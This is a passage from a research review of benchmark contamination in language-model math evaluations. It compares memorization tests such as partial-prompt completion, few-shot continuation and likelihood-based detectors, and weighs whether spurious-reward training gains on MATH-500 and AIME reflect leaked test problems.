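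AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 show the clearest contrast. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems whether it was given the full text or only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it solved five problems from the full text, one from 80%, and none from 60% or 40%. These counts are small, but averages over 16 sampled answers show the same difference. Cutting the text to 40% lowered the AIME 2024 average from 18.3% to 14.2% and the AIME 2025 average from 6.9% to zero.

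Even so, a correct answer to a partial problem doesn't prove that the model had stored the answer. It may have recalled only the rest of the question and then solved it. Solving the 2²⁴ problem would be easy, since 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power whenever *n* divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1.

The complex-number problem also leaves it unclear whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out. After completing the question, Qwen2.5-7B correctly reduced the expression to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, whose maximum is √(324² + 432²) = 540, the right answer. The working is sound, and a model that remembered only the question could have produced it.

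Another AIME 2024 example is harder to explain that way. The problem asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (*a*, *b*, *c*) that add up to 300 and satisfy a further equation. Given the first 40% of the problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest, including the value 6,000,000 in the equation. It then wrote a Python program to try all the possibilities and gave "601" as the output. The program was never run, and it would have had to check the 45,451 triples that add up to 300. The answer is correct, but no calculation in the response leads to it, so it most likely came from memory.

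Wu and colleagues see the worked solutions and code in such responses as a sign that the training data contained benchmark problems with detailed solutions. That seems right for some of the problems, but one can't tell how many from the overall figure of 53.6%, which includes both answers the model recalled and answers it worked out after recalling the question.

The prompt format also has a large effect on the result. When Wu and colleagues wrapped the same partial problems in the official chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer accuracy with 60% of each problem shown fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. The number of AIME 2024 problems it answered correctly fell from four to none. A researcher who ran the test only with the template would have found much weaker evidence of memorization in the same model.

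### Newer Qwen models and other families

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems exactly. The rate rises with size, as one would expect if larger models retain more of their training data. The largest model also completed 48.2% of the AMC problems and a third of AIME 2024, more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. None of the Qwen3 base models completed a problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench when given the same fraction. Switching from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 therefore doesn't avoid contamination in the older benchmarks.

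A low completion rate in a post-trained model is weak evidence that its base model was clean. The post-trained Qwen3 models had much lower completion rates than their base models. Qwen3-8B, for example, completed 5.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 32.0% for its base model, and no AMC problems, compared with 41.0%. Post-training can hardly have removed these benchmarks from the data that the base model learned from. It more probably changed how the model responds to an unfinished question.

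*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. For the Llama and OLMo2 models, ROUGE-L and answer accuracy stayed low and did not clearly rise as the prompts grew longer. Qwen3-8B showed a weaker version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pattern, which fits its lower rate of exact completions in the earlier study.

The two groups disagree about MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues treat both it and MATH-500 as contaminated because scores on these two benchmarks changed the most when training used spurious rewards. They also report that ROUGE-L and answer accuracy rose sharply on problems that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards.

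Neither point is strong evidence of a leak. Scores can also change because the model has learned to format its answers, and problems selected because the model came to answer them correctly will tend to show higher accuracy after training. Wu and colleagues found one exact completion among 272 problems, which is more direct evidence about whether the base model had memorized them and suggests that MinervaMath is mostly uncontaminated for Qwen2.5. The model could still have stored answers without the exact wording of the questions, which their test would not detect.

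Llama may not be a clean comparison either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the base model of one distilled Llama variant as contaminated on MATH-500. Llama3.1-8B completed 19 MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, which is far fewer than either Qwen2.5 model but too many to dismiss, so the completion results neither confirm this claim nor rule it out. It is safest to treat Llama as much less contaminated on this benchmark, while allowing that it may have been trained on some of it.

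### Letting the model write on

Partial-prompt completion gives the model part of the text it is supposed to remember, so clues in that part could explain some of its success. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids this with few-shot continuation, in which the prompt contains no part of the problems that count as leaked.

As in an ordinary test of a base model, the prompt starts with a few solved examples to establish the format (eight for GSM8K and four for MATH-500) and ends with one test question. The researchers switch off the rules that normally stop the model once it has answered, and let it write until it reaches a fixed limit, such as 2,048 tokens for GSM8K or 1,152 for MATH-500. A base model will usually write more questions and answers in the same style, and the researchers check whether these are actual items from the benchmark.

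The researchers repeat this for every question in the test set and compare everything the model writes after its answer with the other test items, excluding the examples and the question in the prompt. An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the full question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer in one place. Differences in capitalization and spacing are ignored, but a paraphrase or an equivalent formula doesn't count as a match. For programming problems, the model must reproduce the benchmark's reference program, not just write one that works. Each item counts once, however often it appears.

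Given a prompt that ended with the first question of the GSM8K test set, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out the second and third questions with their worked solutions. It did the same with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and reproduced a misspelling of "example" from the original. This suggests memorization, because a capable model might write a similar word problem by itself, but it would not produce the next test items in order, spelling mistakes included.

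The order also suggests that the training data included a copy of the test file, since web pages that discuss individual problems would not teach a model which one comes next. It doesn't show whether anyone included the file on purpose, because copies of popular test sets circulate widely in public repositories.

The study covered 20 benchmarks and four recent base models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. The first five rows of the table give the percentage of test items that each model wrote out in full. OpenBookQA has simple science questions, and GPQA-Main has graduate-level ones. The last two rows give the average score over all 20 benchmarks, first uncorrected and then corrected for leaked items (the Anti-Hack score).

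| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

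Contamination differs greatly between models and between benchmarks for the same model. MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out most of HumanEval but very little of GSM8K. A group studying reinforcement learning on mathematics would have a very different starting point with ERNIE than with DeepSeek.

The zeros for MATH-500 may understate memorization. When only the question had to match, ERNIE reproduced 2.0% of the problems, and DeepSeek and MiMo 0.8% each, so the requirement for an exact reference answer removed every match. The test could also miss a leak because MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from a test set of 5,000. A model that had memorized the full set in order would mostly continue with problems outside the selection, which the program would not count. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* itself cautions that finding no matches does not establish that the training data was clean.

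The study included no Qwen model, and Wu and colleagues tested none of these four, so the two methods have not been compared on the same model. Few-shot continuation is a harder test, because the model has to produce a whole problem without being given any of it. A model could easily complete a MATH-500 problem from its first 40% but never produce it without that opening. Zeros for the newer models therefore don't show that they have memorized less of MATH-500 than Qwen2.5 has.

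### How much of a score comes from leaked items?

Finding leaked items doesn't reveal how many points they added. The Anti-Hack score sets a lower limit by marking every detected item as wrong. Let *N* be the number of test items, *s*<sub>i</sub> the model's score on item *i* in an ordinary test run, and *L* the set of items that it wrote out in the continuation test. Then

$$\text{Anti-Hack}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\notin L}s_i$$

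The sum leaves out the leaked items, but *N* still includes them. On average, this lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's score by 1.5 points and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's by 16.6. ERNIE drops from first to last among the four models.

The correction goes too far because it gives the model no credit for leaked problems that it could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.21% to 17.21%. It marks 80.1% of the items wrong in advance, so no model could have scored above 19.9%.

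The published figures also allow a milder correction, which scores the model only on the items it did not write out. ERNIE solved 227 of about 260 such items in GSM8K, or roughly 87%, compared with about 92% of the leaked items. If both groups are equally difficult, the leak added around five points to the reported score, whereas the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74.

The same calculation for GPQA-Main suggests a larger effect. ERNIE solved 118 of the 155 leaked questions (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models, which wrote out no complete GPQA-Main items, scored between 47% and 51% on the whole benchmark. ERNIE's reported 59.15% therefore looks inflated by about nine points, and 50% is a more plausible estimate of its ability than the Anti-Hack score of 32.81%. A leak seems to help most on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, and GSM8K had few of those.

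These estimates can also be wrong, because some of the remaining items may have leaked without appearing in the model's output, which would make its score on them too high. The items identified as leaked may also happen to be easier than the rest.

The Anti-Hack score misses the same memorization, since it can only remove what the continuation test detects. All four models therefore keep their full MATH-500 scores, even if they have memorized some of the problems. The score can also remove items that a model hasn't memorized. WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, so a model that has just read one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. Such matches account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost.

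## How often do the memorization tests err?

The WinoGrande matches are false positives, meaning that the test indicates memorization where there is none. A false negative occurs when the model has memorized a problem but the test fails to detect it. Abhishek Anand checked partial-prompt completion for both errors in *How Much Is Left Matters*, an audit of seven models with public weights.

### How the audit worked

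All seven models had already gone through post-training. Two are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion. Two are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math base models on solutions from its larger model R1. The last is Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers publish its training data.

Anand largely followed the procedure of Wu and colleagues on MATH-500, with the same cuts at 40%, 60% and 80%. He flagged a problem if ROUGE-L was at least 75 out of 100. This criterion is fairly loose, and even the invented "perfect cube" ending of the 2²⁴ problem would meet it. The audit reports exact matches separately.

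Measuring false positives requires problems that the models cannot have memorized. Anand used the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. The 2026 exam took place in February, after the release of all seven models. It is less certain that the models had not seen the 2025 problems. That exam is newer than the Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill models but older than Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and the evaluation project MathArena found that similar versions of several of its problems were online before the contest.

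Before the main run, Anand registered four predictions for prompts that show 60% of a problem:

- Every model would have more flags where little text was missing. For Olmo, the rate for remainders of at most eight words would be at least three times the rate for 15 words or more.
- Wording that many problems share would account for at least 30% of the flags.
- No model would complete more than one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems exactly.
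- After a correction for shared wording, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would still have more flags than Olmo.

All held except the prediction about shared wording.

### Endings that a model can guess

AIME answers must be whole numbers, so a problem whose natural answer is a fraction usually defines it as *m*/*n* in lowest terms and ends with "Find *m* + *n*." Once the fraction appears in the prompt, that ending is easy to predict. When the prompt contains 80% of the problem, the ending may be the only part missing, and an exact match then shows only that the model has learned how such problems end.

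When given the first 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of the AIME problems exactly. On AIME 2026 alone the rate was 6.2%, and every model completed at least one problem. At 40% and 60% the models produced no exact matches, though ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of cases at 60%. Anand puts the upper limit of the 95% interval for exact match at these shorter lengths at 0.9%. That figure treats the 420 pairs of model and problem as independent. But all seven models saw the same 60 problems, and the same endings may be easy for all of them, so a limit of about 5% is more realistic.

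These false positives explain an odd result in the original study. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from 60% of the text, but it completed five (16.67%) from 80%. The exam took place months after the model's release, so a leak is unlikely. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B each completed three problems from 80%, and a difference between five and three means little with so few problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore probably guessed several of the 17 AIME 2024 problems that it completed from 80% of the text, and the six that it completed from 60% are better evidence of memorization.

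Guessable endings also matter on MATH-500, where many problems are short. When 60% of each problem is shown, 36% of the problems have at most eight words left to complete. When 80% is shown, 73% do. The table gives the audit's results in percent. All columns except the last are for MATH-500 with 60% of each problem shown.

| Model | Flagged, all problems | Flagged, at most 8 words left | Flagged, at least 25 words left | Exact match | AIME exact match, 80% shown |
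|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 11.7 |

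Depending on the model, 49% to 73% of the flags came from problems with at most eight words left to complete. The decline with length doesn't prove that the short matches are guesses, because even a model that has memorized a problem is more likely to make a mistake in 25 words than in eight. But only the two Qwen2.5 models had any flags among the 55 problems with the longest remainders (two for the smaller model and three for the larger).

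Remainder length also complicates the comparison with MinervaMath, whose problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely completed. Cutting problems at 60% leaves a median of 22 words in MinervaMath and 11 in MATH-500, so length may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the audit flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16.2% of the MATH-500 problems with 15 to 24 words left, but flagged no model on more than 3.3% of MinervaMath.

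Stock phrases were a smaller part of the problem than Anand had predicted. Any model trained on text like OLMo 2's training corpus could produce "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs there 6,519 times. To estimate the effect, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, and kept a flag only if the true ending matched better than 99% of the other endings. This removed 21% of the 384 flags. Most of the guessable endings depend on the particular problem. For example, the last words may repeat a quantity that the problem has already defined.

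### Completing text that was not in the data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the link between completion and training data more directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model completed verbatim when given the first half. After they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

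Some of the deleted passages had near-copies elsewhere in the training data, and others remained there in shorter pieces. A few followed a pattern the model could continue, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, the share of deleted passages that the model could still complete fell to about 1%. So in most cases, the training data had contained something very close to the text the model completed.

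A near-copy of a test problem is nearly as bad for a benchmark as an exact copy, since it can also contain the answer. Near-copies and fragments that get past a word-matching filter may also be enough for a model to reproduce the original wording, which would help reconcile the developers' account of Qwen2.5 with the completion results. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues got a model to reproduce six chosen texts by fine-tuning it on data built to share no long run of tokens with them.

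Ordinary training data also contains many passages much more repetitive than a competition problem. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the deletion experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, and many of the memorized passages it found were software licences and other boilerplate. The 40% figure is therefore not an estimate of the false-positive rate for MATH-500.

### Calibration against other model families

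Checking whether other models can complete the same problem helps separate memory from guesswork. If they can, the ending is probably predictable. Anand calls a flag "specific" if the tested model's ROUGE-L is at least 75 and the median for models from other families is below 50. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is compared with five models. If they scored 90, 80, 60, 40 and 30 on a problem, the median would be 60 and the flag would not be specific.

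When the prompt contains 60% of the problem, calibration lowers the share of MATH-500 flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. The calibrated rate is 5.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and at most 1.6% for models outside that family. As the prompt grows from 40% to 80% of the problem, the uncalibrated rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rises from 13.0% to 35.8%, while the calibrated rate rises from 9.8% to 12.0%. The flags added by longer prompts are therefore mostly for endings that other models can guess too.

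Correcting for shared wording does not change the ranking. It leaves 19.6% of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 6.0% for Olmo, a difference of 13.6 points (95% interval 9.4 to 18.0).

Four of the five models in the comparison group descend from Qwen base models that probably memorized some of MATH-500 themselves. Calibration discards a leaked problem as predictable if three of the five can reproduce it, so the 11.4% is more likely to be too low than too high. A group of models from unrelated developers would give a better estimate.

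*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out more formally when verbatim output is valid evidence that a model memorized its training data, partly because litigants now cite memorization research in court. According to Anand's summary of the argument, reproducing a short passage doesn't show whether the model memorized the text or the text was simply predictable, and a test should include comparable texts from outside the training data and control its false-positive rate.

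### Leaks that the test misses

The R1-Distill models are probably the clearest example of a false negative. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of the larger model, completed 54.6% of them exactly. After DeepSeek's fine-tuning, it completed only 2.6%, and the calibrated flag rates for the two distilled models stay between 0.2% and 3.4% at every length. Someone who tested only the distilled model would find little sign of the contamination in its base.

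It is harder to tell whether the memorized material still helps the distilled model. Fine-tuning may have weakened the memorization or only changed how the model responds to an unfinished question. Anand therefore says only that the result is consistent with a false negative.

Olmo 3 allows a different check because its developers document its data. They removed matches with benchmarks, including MATH, from the later stages of training but not from pretraining. Nobody has yet indexed the Olmo 3 corpus, so Anand searched the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for a 15-word run from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Of the 346 problems long enough for this, 183 (52.9%) had a match, with a median of three copies. With 25-word runs, which are very unlikely to match by chance, 77 of 219 problems had a match.

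The test flagged Olmo 3 on one of the 28 problems that had a match in the part of the search covering ordinary web text, and on 16 of the 163 problems with no match in either corpus that Anand searched. If the flags reflected memory, they should have been more common on the matched problems. The numbers are small and the corpus is only a stand-in, but the results suggest that Olmo 3's flags come mostly from predictable endings.

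The search also casts doubt on using OLMo 2 as an uncontaminated comparison, as several studies do. Yan and colleagues found a low completion rate for OLMo2-7B, yet about half of the searchable MATH-500 problems occur in its developers' corpus. Some of that text may belong to post-training data that the base model never saw. Even so, a low completion rate can't show that a benchmark was absent from training, because a model may not memorize wording that appears only a few times.

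### How reinforcement learning can hide a leak

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked benchmark questions into a model's training data and then tried to detect the leaks. This is a different group from the one that trained Qwen on a single problem. They randomly split each of six benchmarks, including AIME, AMC and MinervaMath, into two halves. They added one half to the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and left the other half out. The fine-tuning data contained three copies of each leaked question with a worked response from a stronger model, along with 10,000 unrelated examples.

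They then applied ten detection methods before and after GRPO on problems from outside the benchmarks. Most of these methods use the probability the model assigns to its own response *o* to a question *q*, averaged over the response's tokens:

$$\phi=\frac{1}{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)$$

These methods rely on the assumption that a model is more confident on problems it has seen, so φ should be higher for them. The Loss method uses φ directly. LiRA divides φ by its value from a reference model, and Min-K% averages over only the least probable 20% of tokens.

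The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked problem gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

| Method | Before GRPO | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1 | 80.1 | 71.8 |
| Loss | 75.5 | 61.3 | 50.8 |
| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 | 50.9 |
| Partial-prompt completion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 52.6 |

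After 156 steps, Loss and Min-K% were no better than guessing. The model still scored about five points above a clean model that had gone through the same stages, so it had not simply forgotten the leaked problems.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. When they removed it, 64 steps of GRPO lowered the Loss method's AUROC by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2. A simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, without clipping, didn't lower it at all. Their explanation concerns the gap in confidence between the two halves:

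$$G=\mathbb{E}_{\text{leaked}}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unleaked}}[\phi]$$

Both averages cover only correct responses. On unleaked problems, these responses vary more in probability, and clipping reduces the influence of the most unusual ones. The update then depends more on typical solutions, so the model becomes more confident on unleaked problems and *G* shrinks. The mathematical proof assumes that the model trains on the benchmark problems themselves, but the experiment with outside problems did not meet this assumption, so the trials with and without clipping are stronger support than the proof.

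Partial-prompt completion did no better than chance even before GRPO, but we can infer little from this about leaks in pretraining. Fine-tuning in this study trained the model to predict the response from the question, not the question itself, so testing whether it could complete a partial question would not reveal the leak. Pretraining also trains the model on the problem's text.

A leak at the end of training was even harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on the leaked half alone, no detection method averaged more than 66% on any model. The models' confidence had risen by similar amounts on both halves, apparently because what they learned also applied to similar problems. This left little difference to detect for methods that compare seen and unseen problems.

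### Does Qwen3 show the same pattern?

Yan and colleagues treat Qwen3-8B as comparable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their main text, and say only in an appendix that Qwen3-8B's pattern is weaker. Alibaba uses the name Qwen3-8B for the post-trained version of the model, which may partly explain the weaker pattern.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base, when given 80% of each problem, correctly answered 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% and none. However, a model can often work out the answer from 80% of a problem, and MATH-500 is much easier than AIME, so the difference in scores may not be due to memorization.

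One of Tu and colleagues' own controls casts doubt on their claim that partial-prompt completion is a high-precision test. They ran it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside mathematics that they regard as unseen. Given 80% of each question, the four models completed between 12% and 23% of the questions exactly. If the questions were unseen, all of those matches are false positives.

The audit, by contrast, found almost no completions specific to Qwen3. Given 60% of the text, the smaller model produced them for 0.6% of MATH-500 and the larger for 1.4%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because post-training can hide what a base model has memorized. Also given 60% of the text, the base model Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 exactly in the test by Wu and colleagues, while the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 8.8% in the audit. Most likely, Qwen3's base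 models also memorized part of MATH-500, but their post-trained versions seldom show it on this test.

### What a positive and a negative result license

A high rate of exact completions from 60% of the text or less is good evidence that a benchmark, or something close to it, was in the training data. False positives may be slightly more common on MATH-500 than the zero found on AIME, because the missing text is often short and therefore easier to guess. Other model families provide a more direct baseline for MATH-500. Given 60% of the text, Olmo 3 completed 2.2% of the problems exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%, so guessing can account for only a small part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6%.

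The same evidence is weaker for a single problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 44 MATH-500 problems exactly and Olmo 3 completed 11, so perhaps a quarter of Qwen's matches were guessable. Before calling a problem memorized, a researcher should check how many words were missing and whether unrelated models could supply them. Even then, a match on the question doesn't show that the model also memorized the answer.

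A negative result supports a much weaker conclusion than a positive one. In a base model, it makes widespread word-for-word memorization unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few copies or reworded versions of the benchmark in the data. In a post-trained model, it is almost no evidence about the base model it was trained from.

Because of these errors, Anand recommends that researchers show at most 60% of a problem and either report results by the number of missing words or require at least 15 missing words. They should use exact match rather than a ROUGE-L threshold, and run the same test on newer problems in a similar style and on models from other families. They should also treat a clean result as weak evidence of no contamination.

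The audit did not test any base models, which matter most for the dispute over Qwen2.5. Its false-positive rates probably apply roughly to base models, since the three AIME 2025 completions by Llama3.1-8B, a base model, fall within the range of the audited models. The false-negative rate for base models is unknown. Anand suggests measuring it with OLMo 2, because researchers can search the model's full training corpus and check its completions against that text.

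## Do the gains survive on problems the model cannot have seen?

Problems created after a base model's training ended cannot have leaked into it, so testing on them avoids the risk that a memorization test misses a leak. If random rewards also raise scores on these problems, the gains can be explained without recall. Researchers have replaced the old benchmarks in three ways, each with its own weakness.

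One way to test a model on unseen problems is to generate them with a program. The supply is unlimited, but the problems tend to be narrow exercises that look little like MATH-500. Newer competitions offer problems of the same type as the old ones, though only a few dozen at a time and not always of the same difficulty. Researchers can also change the numbers in old problems. This usually makes a memorized answer wrong, but memorized solution steps may still help.

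Researchers were testing models on newly written problems before the dispute over Qwen2.5. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new grade-school problems in the style of GSM8K, and some models scored lower on it than on GSM8K. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that GSM8K was contaminated.

### Random arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions and named the resulting problem set RandomCalculation. The operands are whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes built from them. To make an expression with *i* steps, the program takes two shorter expressions whose steps add up to *i* − 1 and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. There are 20 levels, from one step to 20, with 1,000 problems at each level. One five-step problem is

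$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

The bracket comes to 5 − 42,875, or −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by that gives about −0.000365, so the answer is about 8586.000365. A model has to keep track of signs and brackets, but it doesn't need the kind of idea a competition problem requires.

No model could have memorized more than a tiny fraction of the five-step problems. Even if every operand is a whole number, six operands and five operations allow about 10¹⁵ expressions for each arrangement of brackets.

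The usual reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise works badly here, because many answers have a long string of decimals that the model will almost never match. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r = 1-0.5\cdot\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-0.5\cdot\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

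Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error. Suppose the correct answer is 8586. An answer of 8586.5 loses 0.25 for absolute error and almost nothing for relative error, so it earns about 0.75. An answer of 8500 loses the full 0.5 for absolute error but only 0.005 for relative error, so it earns about 0.495. Even 9000 earns about 0.476. A model can therefore get nearly half the reward with rough estimates, so an average reward of 0.5 doesn't mean that it solved half the problems.

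The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 700 problems and measured the reward on the other 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. For comparison, they recorded the highest reward among 16 answers from each model before GRPO training. They used this instead of pass@16, which makes little sense when almost no answer is exactly right.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 answers from the original model. This suggests that reinforcement learning with informative rewards can do more than make the model choose better among answers it would already have given. But the training and test problems were of the same narrow type, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other mathematics.

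With random rewards or incorrect majority labels, the same model either stayed near its starting score or improved slightly and erratically. Any improvement shrank as the problems went from five steps to ten. Following Shao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model learning the answer format. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct didn't pass its best-of-16 score even with correct rewards, and it fell below its starting score with spurious ones.

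They also tried an inverted reward, which is high when the answer is wrong and low when it is right. Performance collapsed quickly. This result doesn't help distinguish recall from ability. An inverted reward contains as much information about correctness as a normal one and trains the model to avoid correct answers, so one would expect a collapse on any problem set, leaked or not.

### Does the failure show that answers were stored?

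Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation for the MATH-500 gains and directly imply contamination. The results are evidence against the simple idea that a mathematically strong model improves under almost any reward. But the RandomCalculation experiment differs from the MATH-500 experiment in other ways besides having no leaked problems.

The two experiments differed in their training problems as well as their tests. The MATH-500 experiment trained the model on a large collection of mathematics problems and tested it on different ones. The arithmetic experiment trained it on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Random rewards might fail on the arithmetic test because training on arithmetic expressions brings out less of what the model had already learned.

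RandomCalculation also tests a different skill. If Shao and colleagues are right that random rewards help by making the model write more Python code, the gain on RandomCalculation should be small even if memorization plays no role. Writing code can help the model organize the steps of a word problem, but it helps little with dividing numbers that have many decimals unless the code is run.

Wu and colleagues also found that the probabilities the model assigned to the numbers in its answers were consistently high on MATH-500 but spread out on ten-step arithmetic, where 0.5 was a typical value. According to one account of clipping, random rewards mainly reinforce tokens that are already very likely, so they would have less effect on the arithmetic. The model's high confidence on MATH-500 could come from memorized answers, but it could also come from the problems being easy for the model.

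Shorter expressions could help separate these possibilities. The published training runs used only five- and ten-step problems, but without the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models did best on three-step ones. If random rewards raised scores on these easier problems, the effect would not require a leak. The case for recall would be stronger if random rewards did not raise scores even where the model was confident.

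Wu and colleagues offer one more comparison between the two sets. They used ROUGE-L to measure how similar the model's responses were before and after training, this time on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Five-step arithmetic | Ten-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect majority label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

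They see the higher similarity on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized answers. But similarity was also much higher on MATH-500 when the rewards were correct, and the choice of problem set affected it far more than the reward did. Much of the gap may reflect the kind of text involved. Two solutions to a word problem tend to repeat the same phrases from the question, whereas two calculations can differ in every later digit once they round a number differently.

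*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes a model of training in which spurious rewards can help even without contamination. To show that its own data is clean, the paper points out that none of its training sets is among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses only the problems used in post-training and doesn't establish that the base model had never seen the test problems.

### Newer competition problems

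Using a newer competition changes the test less than switching to arithmetic does. AIME 2025 took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. That was almost five months after the release of Qwen2.5, and the format was the same as in 2024. Researchers can train a model once and test it on both years' exams.

Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards or incorrect labels raised scores by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but by at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025. The difference of two to three problems is in the direction one would expect if the model had memorized some of the 2024 answers, but the exams are too short for this to be strong evidence.

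The chat template may account for much of the small gains on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 3.5% on AIME 2025 with the template and 6.9% without it. A model that only learned to handle the template could therefore gain more than three points without getting any better at mathematics.

On AIME 2024, removing the template raised the untrained model's average by 6.9 points, from 11.5% to 18.3%. This increase could account for about two-thirds of the gain from random rewards. Recall is still a possible explanation, because the model may also recall more without the template.

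The AIME 2025 results also show a problem with how Yan and colleagues select leaked questions. They treat a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Whenever a model improved on AIME 2025, some of the exam's problems would meet this criterion, even though the base model could not have seen the exam itself. The criterion selects any problem that the model gets right only after training, whatever the reason.

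The 100-problem LiveMathBench would be a useful further test. Wu and colleagues used it to check for memorization but ran their reinforcement-learning experiments on MATH-500 and RandomCalculation, so they don't show how training with random rewards affects LiveMathBench scores.

They did test Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model. Comparing it with the base model shows how ordinary post-training affects accuracy on older and newer problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 sampled answers.

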